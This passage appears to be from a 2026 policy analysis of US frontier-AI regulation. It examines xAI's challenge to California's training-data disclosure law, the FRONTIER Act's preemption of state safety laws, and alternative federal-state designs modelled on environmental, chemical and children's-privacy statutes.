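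Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might check whether a developer trained its model on medical data. xAI claimed that the law was an attempt to influence its models' views, citing a passage about biased data in the legislative record. The judge replied that the passage came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. He also found that the law's terms were probably clear enough, noting that xAI's complaint easily used the word "dataset", which it had called vague.

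But xAI could still win. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts showing that Bernal was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. He nevertheless applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is tougher than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood. Evidence might still show that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that California had demanded more than it needed.

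xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and wants strict scrutiny. It says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California wants the more lenient test and says that xAI has not named a single trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that courts should be lenient with laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

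The judges heard the case on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, because the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the trial judge has paused his proceedings until it does. Meanwhile the law remains in force, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI itself have all published summaries.

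### Forced speech and the state frontier laws

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could threaten the state frontier laws, but its headline goes too far. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal courts in California and eight other western states, but not those that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws. The judges could also rule narrowly, since they are only deciding whether to block AB 2013 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chances were probably "pretty low" but that a win would have serious consequences.

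Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions suggest which duties are most at risk. In 2024 the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other contested topics. It suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but not to discuss those topics in categories the state had chosen. The same year it blocked a duty to assess how online services might harm children, because the duty forced businesses to give opinions on what is harmful. In 2019 it upheld a city ordinance that required phone retailers to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket, even though the danger was disputed.

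These cases depend partly on what counts as controversial, which courts have not judged consistently. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make crisis pregnancy centers post notices about the state's services, including abortion. Judges later struck down cancer warnings as well, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Those rulings are an awkward precedent for AI laws, since experts disagree far more about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the risks of most chemicals.

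The parts of SB 53 face different risks under these decisions. Incident reports are the easiest to defend because they state what happened and when. Reporting to officials in confidence also helps, but it does not remove the risk entirely, because the children's law was blocked even though it required companies to give their assessments to the attorney general, not the public. Publishing a safety framework resembles disclosing an existing policy, except that the law also requires the developer to write the framework. Because developers choose their own risk thresholds, California can argue that it is not dictating opinions.

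The duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable, because a developer must judge how dangerous its own product is using the state's definition of catastrophe. But the company writes the assessment itself and can report little risk if that is what it finds, which would help California defend the requirement.

Bernal's reasoning about consumers would also protect some of these duties better than others. A safety report on a new chatbot may help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but the summaries that large developers send to the state about models they use only internally don't describe a product customers could buy. California would have to defend those summaries as a way to protect the public from accidents, and courts have not settled whether such reports count as commercial speech.

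Legislators can reduce the risk with careful drafting. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question. The same advice applies to Congress, where a bipartisan House bill would have the FTC set disclosure rules for training data.

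## What the 2026 federal bills would displace

No lawsuit has yet stopped a state frontier AI law, so developers who want relief from those laws have a better chance in Congress. In 2026 the White House and members of both parties proposed national rules for AI. Their plans range from suspending some state laws for three years to letting stricter state rules stand.

None of the plans had become law by early December. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. A sponsor can introduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but the bill gets a new number and starts again in committee. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), members are already previewing how the new Congress will handle AI safety.

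| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Effect on state law | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House legislative framework | March 20 | Asks Congress to preempt state AI rules | Recommendations only |
| Great American AI Act | June 4 | Suspends state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | July 23 | Bars "new substantive obligations" on three subjects, with no end date | Introduced in the House |
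| Senate negotiators' draft | September | Overrides state AI laws, according to press reports | Under negotiation when reporters described it |
| SAFE AI Act | November 19 | Sets a minimum that states may exceed | Outline, with bill text to follow |
| Updated FRONTIER Act | November 19 | Depends on the revised wording | Summary, with bill text to follow |

### The White House framework and the June draft

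The Trump administration released its National AI Legislative Framework on March 20. CSIS groups it with the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and December 2025 executive order, all of which treat burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning an AI race with China. The framework is advice to legislators, so a court could not apply it to a state law.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped remove the moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, proposed a bill closer to a federal minimum. According to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*, her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state AI laws only where they conflict with its provisions, and states could still adopt stronger protections.

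On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and that two more members of each party had joined Obernolte and Trahan. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for it. The draft covered workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity as well as frontier models.

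The preemption clause in section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating" AI development, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. It would not have covered negligence law, which applies to everyone rather than specifically to AI, or a rule about how a hospital uses a finished model, which regulates use rather than development.

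Within those limits, the clause was broad. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a blanket rule for development. The clause might have preempted a state law on the electricity developers use in training, for instance, even if the draft had no federal rule on the subject. It is also unclear whether the state frontier laws regulate development or deployment. A developer would call incident reporting part of how it builds models, while New York could answer that many incidents involve models already on the market.

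A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors' next version narrowed the preemption and strengthened the federal powers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, describes it as part of the broader June framework. The act's federal duties determine how much protection would replace the state rules.

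The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred.
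- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a federally licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are adequate.

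The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger still existed.

The federal duties are stricter than the state ones in several respects. The federal definition of a critical safety incident, unlike the states' definitions, covers any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control, even when nobody is hurt. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report, but the July bill shortened this to 72 hours, the same as in New York and Illinois. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued, and they would also apply to smaller frontier developers. A developer in New York would therefore keep most of its present duties, but the state could no longer change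 them. The state's attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act.

The bill omits one protection that California and Illinois provide. It would give whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out.

### Section 9 and its three subjects

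Section 9 of the bill governs state law. It defines three covered subjects:

- disclosure, to anyone, of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, of its test results on those risks, or of a model's capabilities and training where the disclosure relates to them
- audits and other assessments by outsiders, including any requirement to obtain certification, registration or approval in connection with developing or releasing a model
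- reports to a government about safety or security incidents, and about other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm

States and local governments could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The June draft would have expired after three years, but section 9 has no end date.

The list closely follows what the states have done. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the bill matches preemption to the functions the federal act takes over.

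The state rules against punishing whistleblowers would probably survive because they protect employees, while section 9 concerns reports by developers. But a large developer must also give monthly updates to an employee who has complained. A developer could argue that section 9 covers these updates because they are disclosures to a person about how the company manages risk.

A state might also keep part of its framework rule. Section 9 covers publishing a safety framework, because that is disclosure, but following the framework is not disclosure. California could therefore claim the right to penalize a developer that breaks a plan it published under federal law. The developer would reply that a state official checking its compliance is an outsider making an assessment, which the audit subject includes. The state's reading seems better, because people do not usually call an attorney general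 enforcing a law an auditor. A general state law against deceiving the public might apply to the broken promise anyway.

### Does "new" spare existing laws?

The bill does not define "new", and the fate of all three state frontier laws depends on what the word means. A state would read it as referring to time, which would let California keep enforcing SB 53 but not add to it. Developers would read it as "additional to the federal duties", which would preempt existing state laws wherever they require more than the federal act does.

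The states' reading fits the ordinary meaning of "new". Nobody would normally call a reporting duty that has applied since January 2026 a new obligation in 2028. Their reading also gives the word an effect, and judges are reluctant to treat a word in a statute as if it had none.

The rest of the sentence favors the developers. Section 9 stops states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers laws already in force. Legislators who want to spare older laws usually give a cutoff date, as California did when it overrode city rules adopted since the start of 2025. The word "new" also describes the obligations, not the laws that impose them. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but no developer needs an audit before 2028. If section 9 took effect in 2027, the audit obligation would arguably be new even though the law already existed.

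The sponsors' summary supports the same reading. It describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States had already enacted all three when the members introduced the bill, so under the states' reading the clause would not preempt any of them. But members of Congress do not vote on a summary, and a judge who thought that "new" had one clear meaning might not consult it.

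Developers probably have the stronger argument overall, but it would also limit what they could win, because if "new" means "additional", a state may keep a duty that adds nothing to the federal one. New York's deadline is the same 72 hours, and nearly every incident that must be reported in New York must also be reported under the federal bill. New York would argue that its rule duplicates the federal one, while a developer would argue that having to report to a second government is an additional duty.

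The word "substantive" does little to settle that dispute. Lawyers often contrast substantive duties, which govern what people do, with procedural ones, such as filing a form. Applying that contrast strictly would leave the clause with almost no effect, because disclosure, audits and reports all consist largely of documents. A court would more likely read the word as exempting only minor formalities, which might include sending New York a copy of the federal report.

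Congress could remove most of the doubt by replacing "new" with a date or with "in addition to or different from", a phrase courts have interpreted for decades.

### Developers with no federal duty

The bill imposes no duties on a company whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet section 9 defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size, and excludes only companies that do nothing but deploy one. A state might require a start-up that trained a model with 10^25 operations to publish its safeguards against helping people make dangerous pathogens. If section 9 applies, it would preempt that requirement, and no federal rule would replace it.

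The bill's definitions give the state a good answer. "Catastrophic risk" means a risk that comes from a frontier developer's frontier model. The subjects of disclosure and auditing both depend on that term, so they don't cover a smaller company's safeguards. The incident-reporting subject is wider because it refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and to catastrophic harm, which the bill does not define. Read literally, the bill would let a state require the start-up to publish its safeguards but would bar the state from requiring it to report the theft of its weights. The sponsors can hardly have wanted that, and the simplest fix would be to replace "developer" with "frontier developer" throughout section 9.

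For some larger companies, the gap between state and federal coverage does not depend on definitions. Illinois treats a developer as large if it has $600 million in annual revenue, has trained a frontier model and has spent $800 million on AI over three years, and will require it to have an annual audit from 2028. The federal bill would not require one, because the company's spending is below $1 billion. If section 9 reaches existing laws, neither Illinois nor the Commerce Department could require the audit. Conversely, a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need a federal audit but not a state one.

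These gaps could widen, because the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a company built a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the federal act, and under the broad reading of section 9 no state could act before Congress did.

Section 9 would also create a temporary gap, because it has no delayed starting date and would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to build the system through which developers submit incident reports, and developers would have up to a year to publish frameworks and complete audits. For up to six months, a developer whose weights had been stolen might not have to report the theft to either the state or the federal government. It would still have to tell law enforcement within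 24 hours about any incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart begins.

### The four exceptions

Section 9 preserves four kinds of state law:

1. laws of general application that do not target AI developers
2. rules on how deployers and users employ AI, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, as long as they impose no substantive duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models
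3. laws that specifically protect minors from harm through AI
4. rules on how state governments buy and use AI

The exception for general laws matters most to injured people. Section 9 covers any "other requirement", a term that can include a damages award, so without the exception a lawsuit claiming that a developer should have disclosed a danger might fail. The exception should protect such a lawsuit because negligence law applies to everyone. It would not protect a state statute that made only AI developers liable for inadequate disclosure.

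Another part of the bill does restrict lawsuits. Suppose people injured in an AI-assisted attack sue both the developer and the licensed organization that had approved its safeguards. Section 5 would make the organization immune under federal and state law, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence in federal court. The suit against the developer could go ahead. The immunity may persuade more organizations to do the work, but it weakens their reason to do it carefully.

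The exception for minors matters because the incident-reporting subject is worded so loosely that it might cover harms that are not catastrophic, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to harm herself. A state could safely require companies to report such cases when they involve children. If the state extended the rule to adults, a company that both builds and runs its chatbot could argue that self-harm is a "safety incident involving an AI model" and that no exception applies. The state could respond that the subject's heading refers to frontier AI, and that the phrase "other events" suggests all the listed incidents must bear on catastrophic harm. A court would probably agree with the state, but legislators could settle the point by adding the word "catastrophic".

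The exception for government purchases gives states some leverage over developers. California could no longer require every developer to pass an outside audit, but it could still refuse to buy models from those that had not. Developers that wanted the state's business might then agree to be audited.

### The Senate draft and the November plans

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a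 lobbyist, reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

A duty of care would require more than the FRONTIER Act's frameworks and reports, because it concerns how carefully a company behaves as well as what it writes down. It could also displace more state law. If the secretary accepted a company's proof, the company might later argue that no jury could find the same conduct careless. Monsanto won a similar argument about its federally approved label. Whether an AI developer could win it would depend on the wording of the preemption clause, which press accounts of the negotiation do not provide.

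Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. If Congress enacted such a ban, no state could legalize superintelligence. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked the Senate for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

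Two House plans came out on November 19, after the midterm elections. One was an outline of the SAFE AI Act from Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy adds that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the bill's text.

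The promise's effect will depend on that text. A clause like the one in the federal wage law would keep every state duty that a developer could obey along with the federal ones. A clause that saved only "stronger" state laws would likely lead to disputes over which laws count as stronger.

On the same day, according to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. To turn the July bill into a minimum, she would have to either rewrite its central ban, which blocks stricter state duties as well as weaker ones, or add a fifth exception for stronger state laws and define what counts as stronger.

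### Six state rules under the federal plans

The table applies four of the plans to six state rules. It leaves out the White House framework and Trahan's update because neither has a clause to apply. The FRONTIER Act entries assume that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. The Senate entries are based on a literal reading of the press description, although a finished bill would probably contain exceptions.

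| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Senate draft, as reported | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Probably suspended; the federal deadline is 15 days | Displaced unless a copy of the federal duty survives; the federal deadline is also 72 hours | Displaced | Stays |
| Annual independent audits | Probably suspended | Displaced, even for some developers that owe no federal audit | Displaced | Stays |
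| Training-data summaries (California's AB 2013) | Probably suspended, since they concern how developers build models | Stays, since the summaries do not relate to catastrophic risk | Displaced | Stays |
| Chatbot safeguards for minors | Probably stays, as a rule on deployment | Stays under an express exception | Displaced unless the bill makes an exception | Stays |
| Negligence suit against a developer | Stays | Stays, but not against a licensed verification organization | Probably stays, since negligence is not an AI law | Stays |
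| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Unclear, since release falls between development and deployment | Outside section 9, so implied preemption decides | Displaced | Probably stays |

California's training-data law, AB 2013, shows how much narrower the July bill is than the June draft. Section 9 would preempt training disclosure requirements only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013's required disclosures on matters such as copyright do not, so xAI would have to keep fighting the law on First Amendment grounds. A state law requiring developers to disclose whether they trained a model on dangerous virology data would be more vulnerable to preemption, because that disclosure does relate to catastrophic risk.

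The ban on release is the hardest case. If a state forbade anyone to release a model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, section 9 would not displace the ban, because the ban requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. If the state instead let developers release such a model after a state laboratory had certified its safeguards, section 9 would displace that rule, because it counts any approval a developer needs before release as an audit. The bill would thus displace the milder licensing rule but not the outright ban.

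A developer could still attack the ban as an obstacle to the federal purpose. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary may stop a model only if the risk is imminent, must allow the developer a hearing, and must lift the order when the danger passes. The licensed organizations judge safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A permanent state ban that ignored benefits would upset that balance, much as an immediate airbag requirement upset the Transportation Department's plan in *Geier*. The developer could add that the exception for deployment rules does not cover state duties concerning release, which suggests that Congress wanted states to stay out of the subject.

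The state's reply rests on the bill's wording. Section 8 makes the emergency power the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but only for "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States". The bill names even the president among those who might try to stop a model, but does not mention the states. The limit on the deployment exception also does little to help the developer, since a law outside the three subjects needs no exception. The bill does not require a company to release a model, so a developer can obey both state and federal law by holding it back.

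The state would have the better chance of winning under the July text because several justices are skeptical of arguments based on congressional purpose. It would lose that advantage if Congress extended section 8's exclusivity rule to state officials.

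## Arrangements between a minimum and a maximum

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating three subjects, while the SAFE AI Act outline would let them regulate as strictly as they like. Congress can also choose an arrangement in between, such as letting one state go further, delaying preemption until a federal agency has acted, putting an end date on preemption, or writing one federal rule that states help enforce. States can also choose to defer to a federal rule.

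To compare these designs, suppose that federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and that New York still wants the report within 72 hours.

### A waiver for one leading state

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, because manufacturers could have faced a different standard in every state. It made an exception for California, which had begun controlling vehicle pollution a decade earlier. Under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, California may ask the EPA for a waiver that lets it enforce its own standards.

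The EPA has limited grounds for refusing a waiver. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. The agency must then grant the waiver unless it finds that this judgment was arbitrary, that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the act's requirements for federal vehicle standards. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards if they make no changes and give manufacturers two years' notice, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

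For about fifty years the system was fairly stable. *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) reports that the EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully denied only one. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia have adopted some of California's standards, and California estimates that the states following them account for about 40 percent of new car registrations. The federal government also borrowed most of its first emission standards from California, and Congress required diagnostic devices in new cars two years after California did.

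When the EPA considered a waiver for California's clean-car program, a fuel industry trade association objected that the state was setting policy for everyone. It argued that the electric-vehicle requirement would raise prices for car buyers across the country.

In 2025, the Trump administration and Congress used the Congressional Review Act against the waivers. This 1996 law lets Congress cancel a new agency rule by simple majority. The EPA had always treated a waiver as a decision about one applicant, not as a rule, but that February it relabeled three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress. One allowed California to end sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the 1996 law did not apply, but the Senate adopted a new interpretation of its procedures and voted to cancel the waivers anyway. President Trump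 signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025.

The 1996 law also forbids an agency to reissue a canceled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. That might prevent a later administration from restoring the waivers. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, arguing among other things that they violated the separation of powers. No court has decided that question. The latest ruling that the Climate Litigation Database lists for *California v. United States*, from July 2026, concerned only which trade groups could join the case.

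In June and July 2026, the EPA sent Congress six more waivers, some more than a decade old. California sued over the first four, and on September 2 Judge Beryl Howell granted the state a preliminary injunction, noting that the EPA had stated in the waiver decisions that they were not rules (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). The administration appealed, and senior Republican senators backed the appeal on November 4. By then, the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

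Under an AI law built on this model, whether New York could keep its 72-hour rule would depend on which state Congress chose to lead. California would be the natural choice, since it passed the first frontier law and has most of the large developers. But California allows 15 days, so New York would lose its shorter deadline unless California adopted it too and obtained a waiver. If Congress chose New York, the 72-hour rule could take effect once the federal agency approved it, and Illinois could copy it.

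The design suits reporting rules better than training rules, because a developer trains a single model for all states, whereas a carmaker can build different versions of a car for California and Texas.

The main weakness is that the leading state's authority depends on a permission that federal officials can challenge. Congress could instead write that state's right to exceed the federal rule into the statute. Federal officials would then have no agency decision to relabel as a rule, and Congress could take the right away only by passing an ordinary law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

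### Preemption only after the agency acts

Congress tried a different compromise when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Under the amended law, states may restrict a chemical until the EPA either finds that it poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule restricting it. After that, states lose this power only over the subjects that the agency considered. If the EPA studied a solvent's danger to factory workers but not its use in toys, a state could still ban it in toys.

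Preemption can also start earlier, but only temporarily. Once the EPA defines the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, states may not pass new restrictions on that chemical until the agency publishes its evaluation or its legal deadline expires, whichever comes first. Existing restrictions stay in force during this pause. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* notes that the pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals the agency reviewed.

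A state may request an exemption during the pause or after a final federal decision. The EPA must grant an exemption from the pause if the state has a concern based on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor cause a violation of federal law. If the agency does not answer within 110 days, the exemption is approved automatically ten days later. Exemptions are harder to get after a final federal decision, because the state must show compelling conditions, the EPA may refuse, and a request is not approved automatically if the agency fails to answer.

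The 2016 amendments also preserved every state restriction on a specific chemical that predated April 22, 2016. The fixed date avoids the kind of dispute that could arise over the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act.

If a federal AI law followed this pattern, New York's 72-hour rule would stay in force while the federal agency wrote its own reporting rule. After that, whether New York's rule survived would depend on the law's wording. The chemicals law preserves state reporting duties that federal law does "not otherwise" require. Under that wording, a developer would argue that New York could not demand a report federal law already required, and New York would reply that federal law did not require it within three days. Drafters could prevent this dispute by also preserving state duties to report sooner, or by setting a cutoff date that preserved New York's law entirely.

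The model depends on the agency acting quickly, which the EPA has not done. Bergeson & Campbell, a chemicals law firm, counted 38 substances at some stage of the EPA's process and found the agency behind Congress's schedule. *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that a court has ordered the EPA to finish ten evaluations by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) found that a missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation, though few states had regulated them.

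Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the amendments, says chemical manufacturers supported them largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) summarizes Freedhoff's view that the changes have not worked as Congress intended, because chemicals do not move through the process predictably.

From the states' point of view, the safeguard worked, because they regained authority when the agency was late. The FRONTIER Act lacks this safeguard, because its preemption would start before some of its federal duties do. But the authority to act protects nobody if states don't use it, and they mostly haven't for these chemicals. This danger is smaller in AI, where three states have already passed laws that would stay in force during any federal delay.

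### An end date

A sunset provision ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act draft is an example.

The draft would probably have suspended New York's 72-hour rule, but preemption does not repeal a state law. When the three years ended, New York could have enforced its deadline again without a new vote in its legislature. If the federal reporting duty had continued after the preemption ended, it would have changed from a maximum to a minimum.

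Supporters can present a maximum that expires as a fair trade. Companies get a period with one set of rules, Congress gets time to see how they work, and the states get their power back unless someone makes the case for a longer ban. The sunset also means that companies must persuade Congress to extend the maximum, whereas people who want stricter state rules would have to persuade Congress to change a permanent one.

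Sunset clauses do not always end preemption, however. Congress also set a three-year limit on its 1998 ban on state taxes on internet access, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was concerned that the draft would have blocked laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when stronger models may make the risks harder to deny. Bullock was also concerned that the country might be stuck with a 2026 framework indefinitely, because Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do. Bullock still thought the federal half of the draft was the best yet proposed, partly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that no state agency has the staff to match.

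The first concern is the stronger one, since AI can change a lot in three years and restoring a state's law wouldn't undo an accident that happened while it was suspended. The second assumes that Congress would renew the ban. It might, as it did with the ban on internet taxes, but a ban on taxes is popular with voters, whereas the Senate overwhelmingly rejected the AI moratorium. Congress could reduce both risks by having the preemption end early if the federal agency missed its deadlines. For example, if the Commerce Department had no working system for incident reports after 180 days, New York's rule could resume on day 181.

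### One federal rule with state enforcers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, also from 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rules. States may not impose liability that is "inconsistent" with the act, but a state attorney general can sue in federal court when a company breaks the federal rules and harms the state's residents. The attorney general must normally notify the FTC first, and the FTC may join the case. While the FTC has a case against a company, a state can't sue that company under the act over the same violation.

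The best-known result came in 2019, when YouTube and its parent Google agreed to pay $170 million, including $34 million to New York, to settle claims by the FTC and New York's attorney general. The act has also left more room for state law than companies expected. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that families could sue under state law over conduct that the federal act also forbids, because a state duty identical to the federal one is not inconsistent with it.

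The FRONTIER Act would use state enforcers in a similar way. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, state attorneys general who opt in would also receive the redacted results of developers' audits. State participation must be voluntary because of the anti-commandeering rule.

New York would lose its 72-hour rule under this design, and its attorney general could enforce only the federal 15-day deadline. The loss would be smaller under the July bill, which also sets a 72-hour deadline.

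State enforcement helps when the federal government stops enforcing a good rule, but not when the rule is too weak. If a 15-day reporting deadline turned out to be too long, state attorneys general could sue a developer that reported on day 16 but not one that reported on day 14. Congress could address this by letting states petition for a stricter federal rule and requiring the agency to decide by a fixed date and give its reasons, though the states would still have to persuade the agency.

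Companies, by contrast, worry that several governments will punish them for one mistake. The 2016 chemicals law shows how to prevent this. States may copy a federal restriction and enforce it themselves, but with penalties no harsher than the federal ones. A state can't fine a company for a violation that the EPA has already penalized adequately. If the state fines the company first, a later EPA penalty can't push the total above the federal maximum.

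### States that accept the federal rule

The state frontier laws already let officials accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard without preemption by Congress. Under California's provision, published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets such a standard and is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead of the state's, and California will treat it as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

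A developer that opts into a federal standard and then fails to meet it also violates California law. Suppose the office designated a federal 72-hour rule and a developer opted into it, then reported an incident on day five. The report would be two days late, even though it would have met California's own 15-day deadline. The provision could also make voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that chose to follow it. The developer may withdraw at any time, and the office must cancel the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

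If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York would probably keep its three-day deadline, and a developer could send Washington the same report it filed with New York.

None of these provisions has been tested, because Congress has not passed a frontier reporting law. They don't guarantee companies uniform rules, since each state decides for itself and may later reverse its decision. But Congress could get close to a single standard by matching the strictest state on each point. A federal law with a 72-hour deadline and annual audits, as in the FRONTIER Act, could probably qualify in all three states without a preemption clause, although Illinois might object that the bill exempts some companies that Illinois law would subject to audits.

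A state that accepts federal compliance may also lose information. California's law allows the office to designate a federal rule that does not require reports to the state. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which might omit incidents that developers reported only to the federal government. Congress could solve this by giving state officials access to the federal reports, as the FRONTIER Act would for attorneys general who opt in.

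## The case for one national rule and the case for letting states go further

Opinion on how far states should be able to regulate AI does not divide neatly by party. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, both want large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But Maloy wants states to be able to set their own AI safeguards, while Trahan has written a bill that would stop them from adding duties on three subjects.

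### What differing rules cost

Supporters of one national rule usually start with compliance costs. In an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Frazier and Thierer report that state legislators proposed more than 1,200 AI-related laws in 2025 and passed more than 180. They expect this mix of rules to hurt small companies most because those companies lack compliance teams. Obernolte and Trahan make a similar argument in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed published the day they released their June draft. They want to spare innovators from "dozens of different legal regimes".

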